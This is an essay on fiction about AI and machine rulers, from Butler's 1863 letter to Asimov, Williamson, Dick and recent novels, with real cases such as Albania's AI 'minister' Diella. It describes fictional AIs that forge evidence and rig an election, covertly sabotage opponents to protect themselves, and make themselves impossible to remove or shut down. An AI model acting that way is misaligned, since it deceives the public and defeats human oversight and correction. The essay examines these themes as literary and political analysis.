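# Superintelligent machines that seek political power in fiction, and what the stories show about public intuitions on AI risk

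## The machine ruler in fiction: definitions and a short history

In Thomas R. Weaver's novel *Artificial Wisdom*, first self-published in 2024, the nations of the world agree in 2050 to elect a single leader to steer humanity through a climate catastrophe. The two remaining candidates are Lawrence Lockwood, a former US president, and Solomon, the first "artificial intellect" to hold political office, according to Random House's page for the novel. Solomon already governs the Floating States, man-made islands that roam the seas to avoid bad weather, and its inventor gave it an imperative to save the human race, as Saffer (2025) recounts in *Review of "Artificial Wisdom"*. It offers voters a cold, rational style of leadership, according to Publishers Weekly's review (2025). The post carries absolute power, but, as the reviewer Warwick notes, people expect the winner to retire when the work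 is done, as the occasional dictators of the Roman Republic did. It is unclear how far this precedent applies to a candidate that will never grow old.

Stories about machines that govern people go back to the nineteenth century, and since the 1940s writers have returned to them in nearly every phase of computing. In some the machine wins an election, in others a government gives it a job that nobody can later take back, and in others it runs things while people still believe they are in charge. Revolts against a more or less benign mechanical ruler have long been commonplace in the genre, according to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Computers*. Such stories show what professional writers thought their readers would find plausible, frightening or acceptable. They are therefore some evidence of public intuition, meaning what people without special knowledge believe before they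 have studied a question, but the evidence is indirect because writers and readers can worry about different things.

### Four terms from AI research

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. To qualify, a program that beats the world chess champion would also need to plan better than a general staff, argue better than a trial lawyer, and outperform specialists at most other mental work.

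An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over decisions, whether by force, deceit or gradual handover, and humans can no longer take that control back. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer command of its nuclear missiles, and the computer then uses the missiles to stop anyone from taking command back. A bank that lets a program approve loans has also delegated decisions, but this is not a takeover because the bank can reverse it.

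Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the robots are neither broken nor malicious, but they follow their orders to serve people and guard them from harm by forbidding people anything that might hurt them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources, influence and continued operation. A machine built to prevent war and a machine built to make paperclips would both fail at their task if someone switched them off, so each would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If the thesis holds, a machine could seek political power without anything like the ambition or vanity that drives most fictional tyrants.

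### Neighbouring plots

Skynet, the military computer network in the film *The Terminator* (1984), is the best-known hostile machine in popular culture, but it is not a ruler. It sets off a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. It has enemies but no subjects, so the political questions never come up: whether people consented, whether they could withdraw consent, and whether life is better or worse under the machine than before it. The merged military computers in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also fall just short of being a ruler. They kill everyone on Earth except five people, whom they keep alive to torture, so they have total power over humans but hardly govern them.

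In other stories a computer is at the centre of the state, but people still command it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) as examples of stories in which well-meaning elites of politicians and technicians use computers repressively. It can be hard for citizens to tell whether the computer or a group of people is in command, as two older stories summarised in Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962) show. In "Sam Hall" a totalitarian government depends on a computer to control the population, and the chief programmer brings on a revolution by planting false records that blame acts of rebellion on a man who does not exist. In "2066: Election Day" the public believes that a computer tests everyone who wants to be president and selects the best qualified, but a small group of men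 who know how to fool the computer decide beforehand whom it will select.

The line between human and machine rule is not always clear. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a small class of technocrats holds the only meaningful jobs, but Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, places real political power in the country's central computer, EPICAC XIV. A fair test is whether the people at the top could overrule the machine and continue governing. If they could not, their titles are weak evidence that they rule.

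A machine with wide reach but no superior intelligence makes a different kind of story. In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer leaves behind a program that monitors the news for reports of his death, then issues orders, pays recruits and seizes control of companies' computer systems. It can do a great deal of damage, and it acquires followers, but it is carrying out its maker's plan through triggers and scripts he wrote in advance. *Daemon* is a useful comparison because much of what frightens people in stories of machine rule, the control over money, records and infrastructure, does not require a superintelligence.

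### From Butler to the chatbot era

The plot begins in 1863 with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that makes an argument in the form of a joke. Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published his theory of natural selection four years earlier, and Butler applied it to clocks and steam engines. He argued that human beings were breeding their own successors by improving machines every day. In time man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than in his present wild state. The machines would treat him kindly because they would need him to build, feed and repair them. Butler then demanded the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he added, it proved that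 the servitude had already started.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys many of its machines after a philosopher persuades it that machines may become conscious and enslave mankind. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of evolutionary thinking about machines, counts at least three authors who wrote at length about self-reproducing technology in the two decades after 1860. They feared that machines would outbreed humans. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, still drew on this fear in 1951, when he cited *Erewhon* and said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

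A machine had, in a sense, reached high office in fiction by 1879. In Edward Page Mitchell's "The Ablest Man in the World", an inventor puts a calculating engine into the head of an idiot, who becomes a genius and runs the Russian empire. Most writers of the next half-century worried instead that people would forget how to live without their machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a global machine makes all decisions and meets nearly every physical need, until it breaks down and civilisation collapses. Franklin finds that stories of overdependence were quite commonplace by the 1930s. In one of them, John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent machine sees the danger and leaves for humanity's own good.

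Isaac Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. This let him ask whether a machine might make a better ruler than a human. In "Evidence" (1946), a candidate for mayor is accused of being a robot. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy of 2052 and have abolished famine and unemployment, but then start to glitch, according to a summary in Deseret News (2026). Asimov finished "Evidence" in Honolulu in April 1946, as a soldier waiting to leave for the Operation Crossroads atomic tests, and the timing may be connected to the theme. In these stories he worried about what people do to one another when left in charge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls him consistently favourable to the idea of a machine-run society.

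"Franchise" (1955) raises a more modern worry. A computer, Multivac, forecasts elections so well that it needs to question only one voter, who casts no ballot. Ascher pointed out that by 1962 a real company, the Simulmatics Corporation, was modelling the electorate and claimed to know how certain voters would decide before they knew themselves.

The computers of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic, and writers extrapolated from them to a single colossal machine, in one place, doing the thinking for a whole society. Cold War novels put that machine in charge of the bomb or the planned state. Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) begin with the computer already ruling and follow a revolt against it, while *Colossus* shows the handover itself. The new fears were nuclear war by automatic decision and a central authority that no one could appeal to.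 These fears also appeared in Soviet fiction. In *World Soul* (1964), by Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov, a supercomputer uploads everyone's identity and returns the identities scrambled. Not every writer shared these fears. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the central computer helps the Moon's colonists win their independence.

Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed computer stories in the middle of this period, and her article suggests that fiction may be a poor guide to public opinion. She discussed nearly thirty stories, and few of the recent ones had machines turning on their makers. More of them held people responsible for the instructions they give and the uses they choose. She suspected that fear of domination might trouble the public all the same, and cited a local newspaper editorial that reassured uneasy readers that "one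 can always pull out the plug". A single editorial is thin evidence about the public, and she left robot stories out of her count, but writers and readers may have differed as she suspected. If so, the difference did not last, because fiction in which computers bring catastrophe flourished within a few years of her article.

Colossus can defend its power supply with missiles, while the machines in the network novels of the late 1970s have no single plug to pull. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads from computer to computer, and Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (book version 1977) is about a machine-based system with worldwide reach that hardly anyone knows about. Both novels had forerunners in Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), where every home has a networked computer with a screen and keyboard, and Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein"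 (1964), where the world telephone network comes alive. By the early 1980s networks and hacking had become familiar topics, and stories about machine rulers drew on them for fears of surveillance, tampered records and a ruler with no single location.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people who now read a novel about a talking, reasoning machine may well have used one. Weaver's two books are too few to support general claims about the fiction written since, but their change of emphasis is striking. Voters in *Artificial Wisdom* consider a machine ruler because human government has failed to deal with the climate and because they cannot agree on the facts. In the opening chapter, a television pundit denies that a heat wave in the Persian Gulf ten years earlier killed anyone; in Saffer's summary, it killed half a billion people. In the sequel, due in November 2026, Solomon is in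 power and facing rebellion. According to Penguin Random House (2026), Solomon offers the world one last vote, between merging irrevocably with artificial intelligence and disabling every chip, Solomon's included, to start again in a pre-digital age. The second option, called "Unplug", is a version of Butler's demand of 1863.

### Three routes to power

A route to power is the sequence of steps by which a fictional machine comes to govern. Most of the stories follow one of three routes.

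| Route | How the machine comes to govern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Voters elect it, or officials appoint it, to a recognised post | Thomas R. Weaver, *Artificial Wisdom* (2024) |
| Delegation | People hand it decisions, at first by choice and revocably, and later find that they cannot take them back | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) |
| Hidden influence | It steers people who believe that they are deciding for themselves | Frederik Pohl, *Man Plus* (1976) |

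These routes to power differ in how much the humans know. Voters who choose Solomon know they are electing a machine, but not necessarily what it will do. The officials who switch on Colossus know they are giving up some control but underestimate how much. In *Man Plus*, computers take over in secret, so people can't object until it is too late. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Pohl presents even this as not necessarily bad.

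Many books combine the routes. Solomon runs for an office that exists to receive powers the nations have given up, so the election is also an act of delegation. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" uses all three. The head of the world government is Stephen Byerley, the politician from "Evidence" who may or may not be a robot. People have openly entrusted the economy to the Machines. The Machines also cause the glitches deliberately, doing small, unannounced harm to the careers and companies of people who oppose them.

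## Machines that stand for election or are appointed to office

Stories in which a machine takes public office tend to follow the same sequence. A crisis or contempt for politicians makes voters willing to try something new, and somebody offers them a machine as the honest or competent alternative. People then argue over whether a machine may hold office. After the vote or appointment, the question is whether anyone can remove the winner. Writers disagree most about the answer, and about whether the machine or the people behind it wanted the power in the first place.

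Fiction about machine rulers can draw on real distrust of politicians. Elected politicians are emerging as some of the least trusted public figures in the world, according to The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), and an official that never sleeps and has no interests of its own has an obvious appeal. Fear of war once made machine rule appealing too. Sims (2016), in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, points out that Isaac Asimov and Philip K. Dick imagined machine governments soon after Hiroshima, when ending war might have seemed worth giving up anything, even self-government. Both writers grant, at least at first, that a machine might govern better than people do. But Asimov fears corrupt and warlike humans more than he fears obeying a machine, while Dick cannot accept a ruler that nobody can challenge.

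### The candidate nobody could test

Asimov's "Evidence" (1946) is almost entirely about whether a candidate is eligible. In the version in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin recalls the strangest mayoral campaign she ever saw. The candidate, Stephen Byerley, is a district attorney and a reformer. Francis Quinn, a political boss who never runs for office himself, wants to stop him. Quinn's investigators report that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, and Quinn concludes that he is a robot. Strict rules forbid the use of robots on inhabited worlds, so proof would end Byerley's career.

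Quinn takes his theory to US Robots, the only company that makes robot brains, and threatens to publish it unless the company helps him. Alfred Lanning, the company's retired head of research, asks what motive it could have for planting a robot in politics. Quinn answers that the public will not tolerate humanlike robots on Earth, but a good robot mayor might get people used to them, and then they would buy robot butlers. The recent novels also raise the suspicion that a machine's candidacy is really a sales campaign.

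Lanning asks Byerley to settle the matter by eating in public. Byerley declines, but he bites into an apple that Calvin offers him. Calvin says this proves nothing, because anyone able to build so perfect an imitation would have given it a stomach for emergencies. She sees only two tests that could work. One is to dissect or X-ray him. The other is to see whether he breaks any of the Three Laws, which every robot brain must obey. Besides the First Law's ban on harming humans, a robot must follow human orders unless they conflict with that ban, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other duties. Breaking one of these laws would prove that Byerley is human, but keeping them all would not settle the question.

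The physical test fails on a point of law. Quinn's side gets a court order, and an official comes to search Byerley's house. Byerley points out that the order covers the "dwelling place belonging to" him but does not mention his insides. When the official replies that a robot has no right of privacy, Byerley answers that a robot cannot own property either, so the order already implies that he is human. Quinn must prove that Byerley is a robot before he can take away Byerley's rights, but those rights protect Byerley from the search that would supply the proof. The official tries a hidden X-ray camera anyway, but Byerley is wearing a shield that spoils the picture. Byerley defends the shield on principle and promises to protect other people's rights in the same way once he is in office.

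That leaves Byerley's behaviour as the only test. Shortly before the vote, he speaks from a balcony to a hostile crowd of about fifty thousand, while a worldwide audience watches on screens. A heckler dares Byerley to hit him, since a robot could not hit a man, and Byerley knocks him down. Calvin tells a reporter "He's human", the papers print her verdict, and Byerley wins the election.

Some weeks later Calvin visits Byerley, now the mayor-elect. He admits that his own staff spread the rumour that he could not hit anyone, and that he arranged the speech so that someone would test it. Calvin then points out that a robot could strike a man without breaking the First Law if the man were another robot. Earlier details in the story suggest how a second robot could have been built. Byerley lives with a disfigured invalid whom he calls his old teacher. Quinn believes that this man is the real Stephen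 Byerley, crippled in a car accident, and that he built the robot to live the life he had lost. The teacher has a biophysics laboratory and spent the three months before the election in the country, and Lanning has said that a humanoid robot would take about two months to build. Byerley ends his career as head of the world government and arranges for his body to be atomised at his death, so Calvin never gets proof that he was a robot.

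Calvin argues that the Three Laws are also the guiding principles of many of the world's ethical systems. A good person looks after himself, defers to proper authority, and protects others even at a risk to himself. A perfectly good official and a robot under the Three Laws would therefore behave alike, and their conduct could not prove which was which. Byerley's record fits both. He boasts that he has never prosecuted an innocent man, and he has never asked a jury for a death sentence.

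Calvin is right that a spotless record can't prove Byerley is a robot, but it can still be evidence. Suppose a robot would always keep the Laws, and only one human politician in a hundred would have kept them as strictly as Byerley has. His record then multiplies the odds that he is a robot by a hundred. He could still easily be human, because those odds may have been very low to begin with. But the rarer decency is among politicians, the more suspicious a decent one looks, and this is a large part of the story's joke. Calvin half concedes the point by not denying it when Quinn detects "a certain odor of roboticity" in Byerley's mercy.

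Lanning objects that a prosecutor sends people to prison or to their deaths, and the First Law makes no exception for the guilty. Calvin answers that Byerley only establishes facts, while a jury, a judge and an executioner do the rest. She adds that a robot would kill a madman about to burn down a house full of people if it had no other way to stop him, though the conflict might drive the robot mad. Her answer works better for a prosecutor than for a mayor. Someone who sets budgets and commands the police has to accept harm to some people to protect others, and cannot pass the decision to a judge. A robot could govern only if the First Law let it make such trade-offs, and much would then depend on how it made them.

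Calvin thinks a robot would make the best possible "civil executive" because the Laws would leave it "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". She says it would also step down after a decent term, since people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. This safeguard is weak because it relies on the machine's good nature and assumes that voters never find out what they elected. If Calvin's suspicion is correct, Byerley also won by fraud, with a planted rumour and a fake heckler. The Laws do not forbid lying, so they did not stop him. Sims notes that the First Law outranks the duty to obey, so a robot official could also overrule the voters whenever it judged that their wishes would hurt them.

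### Solomon's campaign

The fraud in *Artificial Wisdom* is global, and the reader eventually sees it. The main character, Marcus Tully, is a journalist whose wife died in the Persian Gulf heat wave. According to Warwick, an anonymous source tells Tully that Lockwood, the human candidate, was personally responsible for the heat wave. Somebody then murders Martha Chandra, who designed Solomon and is running its campaign. The killer uses a two-part poison, with one part in her perfume and the other in the vodka at a party, according to Books That Slay's *Artificial Wisdom Summary, Characters and Themes*.

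Solomon tells the crowds that logic and cooperation must replace political corruption, but the murder investigation uncovers its crimes. In the Books That Slay summary, Solomon admits that it orchestrated deaths, hacked the financial system and manipulated public opinion to get itself elected. It also doctored a recording of a White House meeting so that Lockwood appears to approve the weather experiment that caused the heat wave. In the original recording, he agrees to postpone it. The summary is unsigned, and its character notes contradict this account by saying that Lockwood authorised the experiment. The publisher, Penguin Random House, supports the general outline in its description of the sequel, which says that Tully released a last-minute report that discredited Lockwood and swung the election, and that he has since learned how ruthless Solomon is.

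Tully knows about the forgery when he publishes the accusation. Solomon shows him simulations of drowned cities, famine and riots, and he decides that humanity may need Solomon to survive. His colleague Livia Chandra, the dead inventor's sister, wants to expose it. Random House presents the election as a choice "between salvation, or freedom", and Tully and Livia quarrel over the same choice on a smaller scale.

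The slogan presents Solomon more favorably than the plot does. The voters cannot weigh safety against freedom, because they vote on forged evidence and do not know what kind of ruler they are getting. Tully does know, but his belief in the "salvation" half of the slogan depends on Solomon's own forecasts. Solomon has just admitted to faking a video, so its pictures of what will happen if it loses are poor evidence.

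Solomon wants the power for itself, apparently so that it can save the human race, which its inventor told it to do. Ruling the world would be very useful for that. This is close to instrumental convergence and doesn't require Solomon to be vain. Some of the humans around it have their own plans. The financier Johan Pedersen, for example, wants to turn its technology into a weapon.

Tully ends the book intending to dismantle Solomon's rule once the world is stable again, but it seems that only Solomon could decide when that is. In the sequel the public votes again, but Solomon chooses the question. The options are to merge with AI or to disable every chip, so voters cannot replace Solomon with another government and leave everything else as it was. Only people who carry a chip may vote, and a simple majority decides for everyone, with no appeal.

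### Machines with backers

The humans have the political ambition in Robert Moran's novel *Lincoln 2.0*, in which a shadowy consultant and a technology billionaire build an AI version of Abraham Lincoln and run it for president. Moran, a pollster who began his career in political consulting, wrote about the idea in an American Mensa article also titled *Lincoln 2.0*. A historical leader suits the backers because voters know roughly what they will get, and because Lincoln left hundreds of speeches, letters and telegrams to train the AI on. It is much less clear what Lincoln, who died in 1865, would think about nuclear weapons or birth control.

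The American constitution is a serious obstacle to an AI candidate, because a president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, and a resident of the country for 14 years. Moran sees three ways round this. The AI's backers could argue that it is a person and a citizen, which he thinks no court is likely to accept soon. They could argue that it is Lincoln, brought back to life, but Lincoln won two presidential elections, which is now the limit under the Twenty-Second Amendment. Or they could find a human volunteer to run in the AI's place and promise to hand over every decision after the inauguration. The consultants in the novel consider the second argument but settle on the volunteer, as Moran explains in Brunswick Review's *AI for President*.

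The volunteer solves the legal problem by serving as president himself, with the AI as an adviser that has no legal power. The AI's supporters would have to trust him to keep his promise, and Moran expects other voters to suspect that the AI is a Trojan horse for a man with hidden motives. In principle, the president could remove the AI simply by no longer listening to it. In the novel, however, some military leaders object to an AI commander-in-chief, and opponents meet on an online gaming platform to plan what Moran calls a second Lincoln assassination.

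Moran's account of why people vote for the machine draws partly on his work as a pollster. His Americans can have anything delivered by drone but do not trust their tap water. They are sceptical of an AI president, but enough of them decide that they have nothing to lose. The AI also has an advantage as a campaigner. Meeting voters one at a time usually moves them more than rallies and advertising do, but a human candidate has little time for it. An AI could talk to millions of people individually at once, without tiring or wandering off the subject, whether or not it would govern well.

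In *2040* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, the Republican nominee is PresiBot, an often faulty product built by a startup called KumbAI. Its Democratic opponent, a Lakota chief, calls it "the colonizers' machine". After a malfunction throws their debate into chaos, the startup's two founders have to keep PresiBot running, calm their team and deal with investors, one of whom offers $350 million for the company, according to Kirkus Reviews (2024). That investor's own company sells technology for controlling people's emotions. Political power in the book is valuable mainly to the people who own the machine. Quinn's theory about the robot butlers was supposed to sound far-fetched in 1946, but Domingos can use a version of it as ordinary business satire.

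In Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), most countries outside an authoritarian Federation have already adopted "rationalization", under which AIs called Prime Ministers act as heads of state. They took office with wide public support, and the remaining human politicians agreed to respect their decisions, according to Grossberg's *Ray Nayler’s Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale*. Pluralistic's *Ray Nayler's "Where the Axe Is Buried"* describes legislatures that rubber-stamp the policies the AIs propose. The legislators presumably still have the formal power to reject these policies, but they no longer use it.

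People who are tired of political conflict want these rulers, and for a while they seem to get what they wanted. Grossberg credits the AIs with sounder budgets, better infrastructure and less human trafficking. But the lives of millions still get worse. In supposedly free London, computers direct a warehouse worker's every movement on the job, according to SciFi Mind's *Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler*. Strange Horizons argues that the countries have fallen for hype and that the AIs only reproduce the old systems in shinier packaging. If so, the novel is as much about people's trust in the machines as about the machines themselves.

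popsciencebooks' *Where the Axe is Buried (SF)* (2025) calls the AI Prime Ministers' posts permanent, and there seems to be no election that could remove them. It also considers the premise extremely unlikely. Their rule ends when one of the AIs starts doubling energy prices every few minutes. A mob storms the government building, and reports arrive of other AIs failing around the world. One character later takes comfort from "a thousand different ways of living together being tried out".

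### Candidates and a minister outside fiction

Real AI candidates have so far resembled Moran's volunteer more than Solomon. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could stand, which ruled out the chatbot, but Miller himself was eligible and stayed on the ballot. He lost, with a few hundred votes. In the same year a British businessman, Steve Endacott, stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and offered to let a chatbot's conversations with constituents guide his votes. He received fewer than 200 votes. If either man had won, he would have held the office himself, and his promise to follow the chatbot would have been no more binding than other campaign promises.

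An artists' collective launched Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022. Its public face was a chatbot called Leader Lars. The collective based the chatbot on the policies of Danish fringe parties and meant it to represent the 20 per cent of Danes who do not usually vote. The Jakarta Post notes that Leader Lars was never going to be a candidate. Human members would have carried out its platform in parliament, but the party collected too few signatures to take part in the election.

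AI politicians have won only a handful of votes, but there are projects to create them in several countries. In *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, Staunæs describes a "Synthetic Summit" he organised at an art gallery in Aarhus in 2025, with AI politicians from Poland, New Zealand, Sweden, Brazil, Finland and Japan as well as Leader Lars. The summit was partly an art exhibition, so it is weak evidence that voters want such candidates. Staunæs draws a useful principle from it, arguing that a system of government is more democratic the more easily the people it governs can interrupt it and change how it works. By this standard, whether the public can still stop a machine matters more than whether it won an election, and Nayler's Prime Ministers would do badly.

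Albania has gone further and given an AI the title of minister. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an avatar in traditional dress, as minister for public procurement. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's online services platform. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles. Rama called Diella "transparent, incorruptible, and constitutional", while the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional, according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. There is a serious case for the idea, since standard, automated procedures could leave officials less room to favour their friends.

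Rama's statements about Diella's authority are hard to reconcile. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that he said at the announcement that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details of human oversight. But he has also said that his government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian article based on reporting by El País. McGill International Review likewise notes that Diella does not have sole control of procurement. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake as minister or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the programmer.

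Speaking from a screen in parliament, the avatar told its critics that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to, and that its loyalty was "mathematical". Calvin likewise argued that a robot official would be free of corruption and prejudice, but she could point to laws built into every robot's brain, while Albanians have to rely on the people who run the software. Digi24 reports that anti-corruption prosecutors have since put the head of the state agency that designed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged public tenders. These are accusations, and they concern the agency's staff rather than anything Diella did. Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, describing Diella as a smokescreen for embezzlement. Even if that is wrong, a minister with no relatives or friends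 to favour is not much protection against corruption among the people who maintain it.

The government may also have to stop using Diella's face, which it modelled on the actress Anila Bisha under a contract that ended on 31 December 2025. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she has sued the government, arguing that she agreed to appear only on the online services platform, and has asked the court to stop the use of her image while it hears the case. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

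In April 2026, Hasanaliaj was still asking in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. If Rama's description is accurate, his ministers and officials are in charge, and Diella is a tool with an official title. Albanians who want to remove Diella through an election would have to vote Rama out.

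## Machines that are handed control and cannot be removed

If Rama's description of Diella is accurate, Albania could switch it off tomorrow and officials would go on awarding contracts. In four of the best-known stories of machine rule, by contrast, people give a machine a job and cannot take the job back when they want to.

In these stories, people delegate a task to a machine because it does the task better than they do. They come to depend on the machine, and the older ways of doing the work disappear. The machine's decisions become too fast or too complicated for anyone to check. When something alarms people, they try to take the power back and fail. Only the delegation requires a decision, and dependence and ignorance can then grow while everyone is pleased with the results, so people may be unable to say when they lost control. D. F. Jones's *Colossus* is an exception, because its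 President hands over nearly everything at once.

The obstacle to removing the machines differs from story to story, so no single remedy would work in all of them. An off switch would have saved the Americans in *Colossus*. The people in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" could probably stop their Machines, but they do not know they have a reason to, and many of them might starve if the Machines stopped.

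### Errors with a purpose

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov divides the Earth into four regions and gives each one a Machine to run its economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that the Machines are making mistakes. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine has produced too little, and a few thousand hydroponics workers in Tientsin have temporarily lost their jobs. The losses are small, but the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes.

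Dependence on the Machines is easiest to see in the Eastern Region, where 1.7 billion people live largely on yeast. The growers keep more than two thousand strains, and the popular ones can no longer live on salts and sugar alone. One needs a particular vitamin and another needs seventeen amino acids. The Machine forecasts which flavours people will want and makes sure the right chemicals are ready. Ching Hso-lin, the official in charge of the region, admits that his job is largely a sinecure. His counterpart in the Tropics, Lincoln Ngoma, calls the Machine a labour-saving device and says his people could manage without it, only more slowly. He may be right about the Tropics, but the Eastern Region could hardly take that risk with its food supply.

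Nobody can check the Machines, either. Byerley asks Vincent Silver, the research director of US Robots, to have his staff inspect them, and Silver replies that no human could. His predecessors spent years designing one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process until the brains were ten steps beyond anything a mathematician could follow. When Byerley then shows a Machine its own steel decision and the bad results, and asks it to explain the difference, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

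Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful industrialists who resent taking orders from a computer. Most of the men involved in these failures are members, and he thinks they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and to make every applicant for an executive or technical job sign an oath that he is not a member. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the plan will fail because nobody can really disobey a Machine. A Machine learns how far each executive tends to stray from its instructions and slants them so that straying produces the result it wants.

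Calvin believes the Machines made the mistakes on purpose. They have stretched the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. In a very early form of instrumental convergence, the Machines must protect themselves because losing them would wreck the economy and so harm humanity. They do this by easing their enemies out of important jobs.

Both theories explain why members of the Society keep failing, but the account given by Francisco Villafranca, the engineer on the canal, favours Calvin's. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's answer exactly and that it gave a different answer when investigators ran his figures again. Byerley's theory implies that Villafranca lied to save his reputation, while Calvin's implies that he told the truth and nobody believed him. If Calvin is right, the Machine also risked people's lives, because its false answer led to a cave-in, though Ngoma recalls that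 nobody died.

Calvin admits that she is guessing. Anyone who accepts her guess will see a hidden purpose behind every mistake, and so will have no way to recognise a Machine that has simply gone wrong.

The Machines have no weapons or police, and Byerley remarks that they cannot force anyone to obey. They are safe from removal because people need them and do not know what the Machines are doing. Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces had always determined that future. Her comparison makes the Machines look better than they are, because they have taken over much of what governments used to do, and people have often removed governments, unlike a drought.

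### Service that nobody may refuse

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) are open about what they want. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, is on his way home when he finds a new shop run entirely by sleek black robots called humanoids. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service.

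A humanoid visits Underhill's office with the papers, and when he refuses to give up his business it tells him "You have no choice, really." When he orders it out, it invites him to consult a lawyer and leaves. The next few hours suggest that a lawyer could not have helped. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank, which has just received a very large deposit from the humanoids, refuses Underhill another loan. The trucking company that delivers his stock has already signed itself over. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and explains that it is helping the police temporarily, until people are supervised so completely that nobody needs police.

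Each neighbour who accepts the offer deprives Underhill of a customer, employee or lender he would need in order to refuse it. Nobody has used force against him, and the neighbours choose freely, at least at first, but their combined decisions leave him no choice.

The humanoids follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Obeying and guarding conflict whenever someone wants to take a risk, and the humanoids always put guarding first. They intend to stop people from driving, and since they count unhappiness as harm, they later operate on the brains of people who cannot be happy under their care.

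Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed them to prevent human misuse. No criminal or dictator can alter them, but the same protection stops Sledge from correcting them. He and Underhill build a device to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it does not work. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids then tell Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour, which made him believe that he was their creator and had to rebel against them. They treat his opposition as a symptom, so they never have to answer it. After surgery, Sledge is cheerful, has no memory of his former life and does not dispute their explanation.

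Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War, when he was worried that well-meant inventions might end in disaster. In a 1991 interview, he traced its mood to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother was terrified of the place and kept him in a crib long after he needed to crawl. He felt trapped by people he loved and so could not hate. This may be why the humanoids are never cruel, and why the story is more disturbing than one about a robot army. When Williamson expanded it into a novel, his editor, John W. Campbell, had him give the humans psychic powers to fight with, as if ordinary human abilities were not enough.

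### The officials around the computer

In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), people protect a policy-making computer from other people. Unity, the world government since the Third World War, takes its policies from a series of computers, and by 2029 the current one is Vulcan 3. Unity's schools train children to accept the system and its directors owe their careers to it, while a revolutionary movement called the Healers wants to bring it down.

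Managing Director Jason Dill, the official closest to Vulcan 3, has been hiding the Healers' rebellion from it. He is still loyal to the previous model, Vulcan 2, which has advised him never to mention the Healers to its successor in case it orders a massacre. For a while this limits Vulcan 3's power, because it cannot act against rebels it doesn't know about. But Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data, works out what is missing, and secretly builds killing machines. In Asimov's story, published ten years earlier, one of Byerley's officials similarly explains that a Machine rejects any false figure that does not fit everything else it knows. Both writers doubt that people can control a clever machine for long by controlling what it learns.

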